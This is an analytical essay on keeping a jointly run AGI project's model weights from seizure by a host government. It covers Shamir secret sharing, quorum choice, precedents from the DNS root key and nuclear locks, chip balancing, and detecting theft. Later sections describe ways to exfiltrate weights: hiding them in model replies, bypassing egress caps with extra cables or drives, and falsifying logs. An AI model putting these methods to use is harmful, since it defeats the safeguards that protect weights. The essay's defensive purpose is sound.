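A project that keeps its weights at one site depends on the host, and a project that gives every member a full copy loses joint control. Members could avoid both problems by encrypting the weights and dividing the decryption key among themselves. A host that seized its site would then hold a file it could not read. The other members would have their own encrypted copies, and enough of them together could decrypt one without the host.

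This would give weights something like the divisibility of plutonium. Anyone could still copy the encrypted file, but no single member could use it.

### Forethought's nine founders

The research organisation Forethought gives the most concrete version in its plan for a project with nine founding members. The project would encrypt the weights and give parts to each founder, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Forethought wanted to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once the project had built AI that could do nearly all human work. The plan relied on very strong security to prevent theft by non-members.

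Forethought added the condition "if technically feasible" and described the whole plan as work in progress. Its draft treaty has no clause on encryption or custody. A footnote in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a 1979 method, or something similar.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Unlocking the weights would take two thirds of the nine, so any six could do it and any four could prevent it. The first five countries, which make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, would be one short of the six needed. The other four, which Forethought chose for their place in the chip supply chain, could block the Five Eyes by acting together.

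The plan's voting rules would let the United States block the release of the weights, but the custody rule counts each founder equally, so the United States alone could neither unlock the weights nor keep them locked. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 leave out the United States, and any of those 28 could break the voting rules and decrypt the weights over American objections. Forethought gave the United States a majority of the votes to make the plan acceptable there, so American negotiators would probably object to this mismatch. Forethought already doubted they would accept the plan's kill switches.

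In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) proposed a partnership of middle-sized economies with fewer core facilities than members, but no scheme for holding the weights jointly. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these options. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer to Forethought's idea, proposing AI chips that encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body that controls the decryption keys. In a more advanced version, several parties would have to authorise each release jointly.

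### How secret sharing works

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. If six of Forethought's nine founders had to be present, they would need 126 locks and 56 keys each. Shamir's scheme replaces the padlocks by giving each person a point on a curve, and any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and recover the secret.

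In the simplest case, the secret is the height of a straight line at zero, and each member receives the line's height at a different point. Two points determine a line, so any two members can draw it and read off the secret. A single member cannot work out the secret, because any number of lines pass through one point.

Suppose the secret is 5 and three members hold shares, any two of which can recover it. The person creating the shares picks a random slope, 3, which gives the line 5 + 3*x*. Member 1 gets the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 8. Member 2 gets 11 and member 3 gets 14. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, so the count returns to 0 after 16.

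Members 1 and 3 can recover the secret from their shares, 8 and 14. The line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so the secret, one step back from 8, is 5. Members 1 and 2 get the same answer because their shares differ by 3 over one step.

Member 1 learns nothing about the secret from a share of 8 alone. If the secret were 0, a slope of 8 would produce that share. If the secret were 12, a slope of 13 would produce it, because 12 + 13 is 25, which is 8 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so all 17 remain equally likely. The count has to wrap around because, in ordinary arithmetic with positive slopes, a share of 8 would rule out every secret of 8 or more.

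For a quorum of six, the line becomes a curve with powers of *x* up to the fifth. Six points determine the curve, but five leave every possible secret equally likely, so a faster computer does not help someone with only five shares.

Cutting the weights into nine pieces would not achieve this. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a proposal called model splitting, in which each party holds a different subset of a model's parameters. With nine equal subsets, the complete model would need all nine founders, so any one of them could block its use. Eight founders together would hold eight ninths of the parameters and could try to replace the rest by further training, whereas eight founders with too few of Shamir's shares would have no usable part of the model to start from.

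### Sharing the file or sharing a key

Members could apply Shamir's method directly to the weights by dividing the file into blocks and splitting each block into shares. Each share is as large as the secret, so with a one-terabyte model, every founder would store a terabyte. A site rebuilding the model would have to collect six terabytes, which would take about 80 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. The members would have to distribute another nine terabytes for every new version.

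It is much easier to encrypt the file with an ordinary cipher and split only the key among the members. A strong key is 32 bytes, so each share would be about the same size and fit on a slip of paper. Each member could then keep a copy of the encrypted file at home. Forethought's description, in which founders receive parts of the encrypted weights, could fit either method.

Dividing the key among members gives less secrecy than dividing the file itself. A 32-byte key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for anyone to try, but the file stays secret only while the cipher remains unbroken. A spy service could steal the encrypted file now and keep it in case someone later finds a flaw in the cipher.

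The key's small size is also a danger. Limiting a site's network speed would hardly delay anyone copying a 32-byte key. If the key leaked, the members could re-encrypt the model with a new one, but anybody who had kept the old encrypted file could still open it with the old key. Guarding the encrypted file as well would be safer, because a thief would then need both the file and the key.

### The life of a key

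Whoever creates a key in the ordinary way sees it and could keep a copy. A tamper-resistant device can generate the key internally and release only the shares, but the members then have to trust the device's manufacturer. They can avoid relying on the manufacturer by creating the key together.

Each member chooses a secret number and a random slope, and sends every other member one point on the resulting line. Each member then adds the points it received to its own. The table shows three members doing this modulo 17.

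| Line chosen by | Point for member 1 | Point for member 2 | Point for member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1: 2 + 4*x* | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Member 2: 9 + *x* | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Member 3: 11 + 15*x* | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Total, modulo 17 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The totals are the three shares from the earlier example. The key is 2 + 9 + 11, which is 5 modulo 17, but each member knows only the number it contributed. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) uses the same addition to let factories total their private figures.

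Members can also use a key without assembling it. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a scheme in which several sites jointly create a public key that anyone can use to encrypt data, while each site keeps its own part of the matching secret key. To decrypt a result, every site performs part of the decryption and a coordinator combines the parts. In one test on a statistical model, the results differed from an unencrypted calculation by less than two trillionths. This scheme needs every site to take part, but others need only some of them. An AI project could use one of those schemes to decrypt the 32-byte key to its weights, which is far less work than decrypting the weights themselves that way.

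Dividing custody does not protect the weights until someone encrypts them. The machines that train a model hold its weights in usable form, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes building the encryption into the chips. The paper acknowledges that even then, the training laboratory could misuse the model by running it internally.

Members also need a way to check shares. Suppose members 1 and 3 meet to unlock the weights, and member 3 submits 15 instead of 14. The calculation then gives member 1 the wrong key, 13. Member 3, who has seen member 1's share of 8 and knows the real 14, can work out that the key is 5. Verifiable forms of secret sharing prevent this by having whoever creates the shares publish additional values, which members can use to test a share without learning the secret.

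Shamir recommended **refreshing the shares** frequently by drawing a new curve with the same secret. In the example, the members could replace 5 + 3*x* with 5 + 9*x*, which gives new shares of 14, 6 and 15. A thief who combined member 1's old share with member 2's new one would get 10, the wrong key. The thief would have to steal a full quorum of shares between two refreshes. But this works only if the members destroy their old shares, since a quorum of old ones would still produce the key.

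A member's departure raises the same difficulty. Shamir regarded a share as deleted only when no one, including the person leaving, could access it. A government cannot prove that it has erased every copy of a 32-byte number, so the remaining members would have to refresh their shares and leave the departing government out. In Forethought's project, if one founder left, the quorum would still be six, which is two thirds of the remaining eight, rounded up. Three founders could then block an unlocking, where four were needed before. After a second departure, the quorum would fall to five, and the members would have to create shares on a different kind of curve.

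With a quorum of six, the nine founders could lose three shares and still recover the key, and they could replace the lost shares at the next refresh. If they lost a fourth before then, nobody could recover the key, and they would have to pay to train the model again unless someone had kept an unencrypted copy.

### Choosing the quorum

A high quorum makes it harder for a few members, or a thief, to unlock the weights, but easier for a few members to stop everyone else. The table gives the results for nine members, assuming that a thief has a 10 per cent chance of obtaining each share, that each member has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a given request, and that all these events are independent. Both percentages are illustrative.

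| Quorum | Lost shares it can survive | Members needed to block | Chance a thief gets enough shares | Chance that refusals block a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.0003% | 5% |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.0000001% | 61% |

With a quorum of five, theft and deadlock are equally likely. Raising the quorum to Forethought's six makes theft about fourteen times less likely but deadlock about nine times more likely. Requiring all nine members to agree would make the project unworkable under these assumptions.

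But governments do not make such decisions independently. If the United States persuaded its four intelligence partners, it would need only one more founder. A dispute over chip exports might lead the four founders outside that group to refuse together, even if none objected to the request itself. The risks of both collusion and deadlock could therefore be much higher than those in the table.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a similar problem with shared control over starting large training runs. Requiring several parties to approve a run spreads power, but it also gives great power to anyone with a veto, and well-meant vetoes can block useful work. The paper adds that voters need to know what they are approving, while some details may be too sensitive to share. A founder asked to unlock a model would want to know its dangers, and that information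 might help someone build a weapon.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares shared control of an AI system to a hiring committee, where one strongly opposed member can usually stop an appointment. Such a veto may suit decisions that can wait. But if several members were under cyberattack and wanted to use the project's best model to defend themselves, a few days of negotiation could be harmful.

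Members can hold different numbers of shares. Shamir suggested that a company could give its president three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. Forethought's founders could use this to match custody to their voting rules. If the United States received four shares and the other eight founders one each, the members could set the quorum at nine of the twelve. The United States would then need five other founders to unlock the weights, and the other eight could not unlock them without it. Any four of the others could still block access. This arrangement would probably be easier for the United States to accept, but if it seized its data centres and withheld its shares, the others could not open their encrypted copies.

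### The internet's root key

Shared custody already protects a key that much of the internet relies on. The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered those addresses. The chain of signatures starts from one key for the root zone, the top level of the system.

IANA manages the root zone, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part before the devices that hold the root zone's signing key will work. Another seven people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them must combine their shares to rebuild that key. IANA checks every year that they still have their shares. No one in either group may be affiliated with the organisations that run the system.

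The two sites are in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, according to slides by Ondřej Filip, a Czech crypto officer. Each site has its own seven officers, and the whole scheme involves 21 people. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists three of the 21 as American and the rest as coming from 16 other countries, including China, Brazil and Tanzania.

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* describes meetings, usually four a year, at which the officers use the root key to approve the signing keys for a three-month period. The officers at the April 2025 ceremony in Virginia included a Swede, a Czech and a Zimbabwean, according to LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. The organisers film the proceedings. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the officers, explains that outsiders attend as witnesses to maintain public trust. The devices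 that store the key can destroy it if they detect tampering.

The officers come from different countries, but all the equipment is in the United States. According to slides from Registro.br, Brazil's domain registry, each officer holds the key to a safe-deposit box containing a smartcard used to activate the device. IANA requires each site to store everything needed to operate the devices, and its published policy includes the PIN, which is the same for every card. If the American government seized a site and forced open three boxes, it could apparently operate the devices itself. The arrangement makes it very difficult for staff to misuse the devices secretly, but it would do little to stop the host government.

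The backup shares have the same limit. Five of their seven holders are from outside the United States, exactly enough to rebuild the backup key without an American. But the encrypted backups are in safes at the two American sites. To guard against seizure by its host country, an AI project would have to keep both the shares and copies of the encrypted weights in other countries.

The root key is also easier to protect than a model because it never has to leave its device in usable form. The device receives a document and returns a signature, which IANA's rules make valid for at most 21 days. If the operators lost the key, they could create another and distribute it for computers worldwide to trust. A model ordinarily has to be decrypted to run. Its weights do not expire, and a new key would not recover them if they were lost.

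### Locks on American nuclear weapons abroad

Another precedent concerns seizure by a host country. By the early 1960s the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, where allied troops might be able to seize them. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending more until plans for locks were under way. American officials wanted the locks to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon", as well as an unauthorised launch by someone mentally ill.

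The White House memorandum *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (6 June 1962) records Kennedy's decision to buy locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) described these devices as cryptographic combination locks. He wrote that they should stop terrorists and rogue American troops, among others, but that the original concern was allies. He quoted a weapons designer who suggested that bypassing one would be extremely difficult.

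An ally that seized a locked warhead would have the weapon but not the code to unlock it, much like a host that seized encrypted weights without the key. The precedent shows that a government can agree to station its most dangerous weapons in another country if it trusts the lock.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, as a precedent for control by several parties because more than one authorised person must take part. But those people could all answer to the same government, and the United States did not share control of the codes with a quorum of allies. The Italian government, according to the National Security Archive, wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory. A quorum of allies would go further towards meeting such a demand than the American locks did, though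 under Forethought's rule no single host would have a veto.

The locks, like encryption, mainly protect something that is not in use. War on the Rocks describes the locks as a way to keep warheads safe in transit and storage before the president authorises their use. Once someone has entered the code, the lock no longer controls how the holder uses the weapon.

### What happens after the members unlock the weights

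An unlocked model is harder to control than an unlocked warhead because it can be copied. Suppose six founders agree to run a model for three months at an American data centre. They supply their shares, and the machines decrypt the weights and load them into memory. Whoever controls the machines could now save an unencrypted copy. If the other founders withdrew their consent the next day and refreshed their shares, the copy would still work because it no longer needs a key.

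Decrypting the weights without assembling the key has the same limit. No single machine holds the key, but the output is still the decrypted weights. In Shamir's example, a machine combines three executives' shares, signs a company cheque and then destroys its temporary copy of the signing key. The executives have to trust the machine to destroy that copy. The founders would likewise have to trust the host's machines to erase the weights, unless special hardware or cryptography could keep the weights hidden while the model ran.

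The effect of a seizure would depend on when it happened. If the United States seized a data centre that held only encrypted weights, it could not use them. If each founder held one equal share, any six of the other eight could open a copy elsewhere. If the United States seized the data centre while the model was running, it could take the usable weights, and the others could still open their own copy. The result in that case would be much the same as if every member had held a full copy from the start, except that the others would first have to assemble six shares.

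The quorum is most useful for models that the members rarely need, such as backups, older versions and new models awaiting a decision on release. It could also protect weights in transit between countries. A model in daily use, probably the project's best, would be unlocked nearly all the time. The members could run it at fewer sites so that there are fewer places to copy it, but the hosts of those sites would then have a chance to copy it that the other members lacked. Even a host that never obtained the weights might learn from the contractor's staff how to make a similar model, because encryption does not protect what the staff know.

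## How much a copied model is worth without the computers to run it

Anyone who obtains a copy of a model, secretly or by agreement, still needs chips to run it. Another way to apply the 1946 argument may therefore be to balance data centres between countries and worry less about the model files.

### Why chips are easier to balance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* contains most of the reasoning behind this view. Unlike data, algorithms and trained models, chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and owners can lock up, and a large cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much power. The paper is about regulating AI developers, not seizure, but the same features would let the members of a joint project divide chips between countries much as the 1946 board wanted to divide plants.

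Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each kind of nuclear equipment under international export controls. The paper proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. A registry would give each chip an identity, and auditors would make random checks.

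An agreement like this could also punish a seizure by denying the host new chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that data centre operators replace their chips and servers every three to six years. A host that could not buy new ones would therefore be left with ageing hardware. The threat is weaker against a host that controls part of the supply chain itself, though in Forethought's plan the four founders from the chip supply chain might together be able to put this pressure even on the United States. The pressure would take years to have its full effect, while the host would have the seized chips at once.

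In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, RAND researcher Lennart Heim said that with ten times a competitor's compute, he would essentially have ten times as many AI "employees". He also called stealing weights a shortcut that could reduce or even remove a thief's need for chips. These remarks are consistent if the thief no longer needs compute to train the model but still needs it to run the model at scale.

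*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, takes the opposite view, arguing that a competitor could offer a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and eliminate the original provider's advantage. That cost may be negligible compared with the cost of training the model, but serving hundreds of millions of people takes many chips.

### What the same weights can do on different numbers of chips

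The one-terabyte model from the earlier example would not fit in the memory of a single AI chip. If each chip has 288 gigabytes, four could hold the weights and leave about 150 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. An operator would probably use eight, a common number for one server, for more working space. At eight chips per copy, 100,000 chips could hold 12,500 copies of the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025.

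Some models need more chips. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. It would need ten of these chips at one byte per parameter, but would fit on eight at half a byte.

Counting copies of a model understates the work they can do, because one copy can handle many tasks at once. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, instead measures the work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then estimates in two ways how many tokens would match a person's working day, from the speed of human thought and from the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take people a known time. Combining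 the two results gave a median of 7 million "digital workers", or about 15 per chip.

That estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range runs from 400,000 workers to about 300 million, or from less than one worker per chip to more than 600. The estimate also counts only work that the models can already do, so 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million employees.

The table compares three holders of the same weights. For simplicity, the last two rows treat every chip as equal to an H100. The training row uses Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, and assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

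| | 8 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model in memory | 1 | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| Digital workers, at 15 per chip | 120 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| Time to train a model on Grok 4's scale | 5,000 years | 4 years | 5 months |

Newer chips would change the figures, but a government with 100,000 of them could still do about ten times as much as one with 10,000, assuming both had the weights. Balancing chips among members would therefore help after a seizure only if the other members had full copies of the weights, or encrypted copies they could unlock.

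### Which uses a balance of chips would limit

Using a model to break into computers takes few chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the update. A small criminal group could afford that, and a government could do it with a tiny part of one data centre.

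A tenfold shortage of chips would hardly stop a government from attacking a few important targets, although more computing does help an attacker. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex attempted hacking tasks of different lengths. With a budget of two million tokens, it could handle tasks that would take a human expert about 3.1 hours. With ten million, it could handle tasks that would take 10.5 hours. Ten million tokens is only about one two-millionth of what Epoch AI estimated GPT-5 produced in a day.

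Defenders can use extra chips to look for flaws in their own software. In June 2026, 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI took this as a sign that AI was finding flaws on a large scale. A country with more chips could presumably check more code, but it would still be exposed to attacks like the one on Firefox, which depend on the delay between publishing a fix and installing it.

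Help with making a biological weapon would probably need few chips as well, since one person could ask all the questions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges a related limit, that some specialised models may be dangerous even though they need little compute. For all these uses, balancing chips between countries does almost nothing to reduce the danger of a stolen copy.

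Economic work is different because the benefit grows with the amount done. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of an engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. A government with a stolen copy and 10,000 chips could make those savings on far fewer tasks than one with 100,000. Heim gave the example of a developer that could serve only 1 million users instead of 10 million. It would collect less data and revenue, so it would have less to spend on chips for its next model. If every member had the weights and a similar number of chips, a host that seized its site would gain little economic advantage.

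A shortage of chips holds a thief back most in training a successor model, which takes the most compute. The training work in the table would take four years on 10,000 chips, and the result would be out of date long before it was finished. The shortage could become more limiting as training runs grow. The proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement projected that by 2030 a frontier training run might use tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power.

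A rival willing to stay slightly behind may need much less computing power. Epoch AI estimated that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about 1/86 of its estimate for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same on Epoch AI's overall measure of ability. Both scores and the Grok 4 estimate are uncertain, but such a large difference suggests that better training methods can make up for a large shortage of chips. A government could also avoid training by stealing each new model as it appeared.

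### Chips outside the project

The 1946 plan would have put every dangerous plant under one owner. An AI project would own only some of the world's chips, and its members could run a copied model on the rest. Global AI computing power had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. A project with five sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each would control 2.5 per cent of that.

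Computing power outside the project is unevenly spread. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that the United States had around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, while the European Union had less than 5 per cent. Australia and South Korea, two of the founders in Forethought's plan, had no publicly known large operational cluster. If those proportions still hold, the United States could run a copied model on at least fifteen times as many chips as the EU, even if the project's own sites were equal.

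A government would have to take most of those chips from companies that were using them, which would be expensive and unpopular, but it could still do so in an emergency. To balance compute properly, the members would therefore have to consider national totals, and either build much more in some countries or limit growth in others.

Building more data centres would take years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical time from approval to the first running chips at 24 months in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They calculated that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life. An AI project that followed the 1946 board's advice to put strategy ahead of economics when placing plants would lose money and time, and competitors outside the project might use the delay to catch up.

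### How fast a copy loses its value

A copied AI model keeps working, just as plutonium from 1946 would still work in a bomb today, but competitors soon produce better models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, changed hands 17 times after February 2024. GPT-4 had led for about a year, but the median stay at the top since then was about seven weeks.

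A model can still be very useful after it loses first place, so a thief cares more about how long the copy stays better than anything available for free. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which no closed model had been clearly better. When it required the open model to score higher than the closed models, the average rose to six months.

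The real gap may be larger. Epoch AI noted that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and suggested that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The scores also suggest a larger gap. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points.

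Open models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by a similar interval. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open model six to seven months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute described the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. A stolen copy would eliminate that time. A copy might therefore be most useful to a hacker in its first few months, which is also when a lack of chips would matter least.

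Chips become less of an obstacle as models of a given ability need less computing power to run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Balancing data centres across countries might therefore limit the use of today's best abilities for about a year, after which an ordinary computer could run a model with similar abilities.

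All these figures come from a market in which many companies compete and some give their models away. An international project might be further ahead, or its members might agree to restrict everyone else. In either case, a free equivalent might not appear within four months, or even several years, and a stolen copy would keep its value until the project had a much better model.

### Whether a copy can help to build its own successor

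A copy would also keep its value longer if the thief could use it to develop better models. Suppose the frontier keeps gaining 14 points a year and the thief's laboratory gains 10, starting from the copied model. After two years the thief would be 8 points behind, roughly where open models were in early 2026. If the copied model sped up the laboratory's progress by 20 per cent, falling that far behind would take four years, and with a 40 per cent speed-up the thief would keep up indefinitely. The 10-point figure is made up, but the example shows how a fairly small effect on research could outweigh the copy's normal loss of value.

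Epoch AI estimated 7 million digital workers for OpenAI, and thought that frontier laboratories together had something like 10,000 employees. If a company used most of its digital workers for AI research, progress might accelerate substantially and produce still more capable workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its compute.

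But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. In the same forecast, the company uses 35 per cent of its compute for experiments and another 20 per cent for producing training data. Heim said efficiency improvements often come from large numbers of experiments, so a thief with few chips might have plenty of ideas but no way to test them.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and much of it comes from companies reporting on themselves. In September, OpenAI published figures on how AI was speeding up its own research. According to Tunguz, a 40-fold increase in spending on compute had produced only three times the work-hours, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that its overall progress would probably not increase as fast as such measures. In July, Epoch AI found little sign that models could learn from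 experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly. That matters because a research assistant that repeats its mistakes needs a lot of supervision.

The OpenAI figures also weaken the case for balancing chips. If 40 times the spending buys three times the work, and the same relation holds over smaller ranges, ten times the spending would buy only about twice the work. A country with a tenfold lead in chips would then have a much smaller lead in research than Heim's comparison suggests. But spending inside one company may be a poor guide to differences between countries, and hours of work are a poor measure of discoveries.

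An experiment could settle much of the question. A developer could give matched teams of researchers the same chips, code and goal, such as training a model to a fixed score with half the usual compute. Some teams would use the developer's best unreleased model and others the best open one, and the developer would compare how long they took. The developer would then repeat the test with a tenth of the chips, since a thief might have no more than that, and continue for at least one generation of models to see whether the gains built on each other. If the unreleased model still gave large gains with few chips, a copy could keep its value even in a country with little compute.

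Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running models. To judge how much a stolen copy would help, outsiders would also need to know how much each developer's own models have sped up its research.

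## Whether the other members would know that a copy had been taken

A stolen copy is most useful in its first few months, so the other members would have to learn of the theft quickly for a response to matter. A seizure under the atomic plan would have been obvious to everyone, but a host could copy the weights overnight and keep the facility running as usual the next day.

### Counting plutonium and counting files

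Nuclear inspectors also look for secret removals. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 kilograms left, so if inspectors measure only 102, a significant quantity is unaccounted for and the operator has to explain the difference.

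A government could take the 8 kilograms at once or in small amounts over many months, but the plant would be short by the same amount either way. The IAEA lists ways to hide such a gap, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant during an inspection. Each leaves evidence that could be found, such as a dummy that fails a measurement or a second plant that is temporarily short.

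Inspectors could check a file by computing its digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. But if a host secretly copied the file, the fingerprint would still be correct and every authorised copy would still be in place, so the inspectors would find nothing missing or altered.

Nuclear accounting also has limits, because plants cannot measure powders and liquids exactly, and a government can try to hide a removal within the margin of error. The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot provide absolute assurance. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the advisers who proposed numerical detection goals in 1977 called them provisional guidelines for planning, not requirements.

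Even so, nuclear inspectors have some time to detect a removal. The IAEA decides how quickly they should detect it by estimating how long a prepared government would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The equivalent for model weights is the time needed to load the files onto chips, which is so short that even a monthly inspection would come far too late.

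### How long the copying takes

The members would instead have to catch the data as it left. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second needs 800 seconds to transfer it. The table gives the times for slower connections and for daily caps on outgoing data. The last column assumes a thief has broken into five sites with the same limit and takes a different fifth of the file from each.

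| Limit on outgoing data at each site | Time to copy 1 terabyte from one site | Time from five sites at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 2 days |
| 5.5 gigabytes a day | 6 months | 5 weeks |

A thief could halve these times by storing each parameter in half a byte, at some cost in quality.

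At the speeds in the first two rows, the copying could be over before anyone had looked at an alert. Capping outgoing data at 100 gigabytes a day would give security staff days to notice, and capping it at 5.5 gigabytes a day would delay the thief until free models might have nearly caught up. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of rules for reaching RAND's highest security level, recommends building the cap into hardware so that it would hold even if an attacker controlled the software undetected. Larger transfers would be allowed only on encrypted drives. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data so that its systems could block unusual traffic. These limits were mainly meant to stop skilled attackers who do not work for a state.

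The tightest cap would restrict what the project could do with its model. At four bytes per token, 5.5 gigabytes is about 1.4 billion tokens of text. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 produced nearly 14,000 times that many tokens in a day. A project could work within the cap if its models did most of their work inside the building and sent out only results. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. The method would not protect training recipes. RAND points out that parts of a recipe can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

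A thief could also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking the replies could lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) concludes that such checks can limit this leak but cannot eliminate it, because a server has to send replies. The checks also need a trusted server that can rerun the model. If the members did not trust the host, they would have to keep that server, which would hold another copy of the weights, outside the host's control.

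### When the host is the suspect

These defences assume that the site's operator wants to stop the weights from leaving. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the building meets the rules. That makes sense for a company guarding its property from foreign spies and disloyal staff, but in a joint project that person might answer to the government that the other members want to monitor.

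A host could get around a cap on outgoing data by running a second cable from the machines to a point beyond the device that enforces the cap, perhaps while its own contractors were building the facility. It could also copy the weights to a drive. Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people to be present in the most sensitive areas at all times, but two citizens of the host country could both be following its orders. It would be safer to pair people from rival countries, and to require inspectors to number every drive and watch its destruction.

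Logs have a similar weakness. A host could alter records kept at the site, so the machines would have to send each entry abroad as they made it. That would stop the host from erasing entries, but the host could still tamper with the machines so that they never recorded the copying. False records at a nuclear plant may eventually disagree with the amount of plutonium in the vault, but there is no similar physical quantity to check against a log of file transfers.

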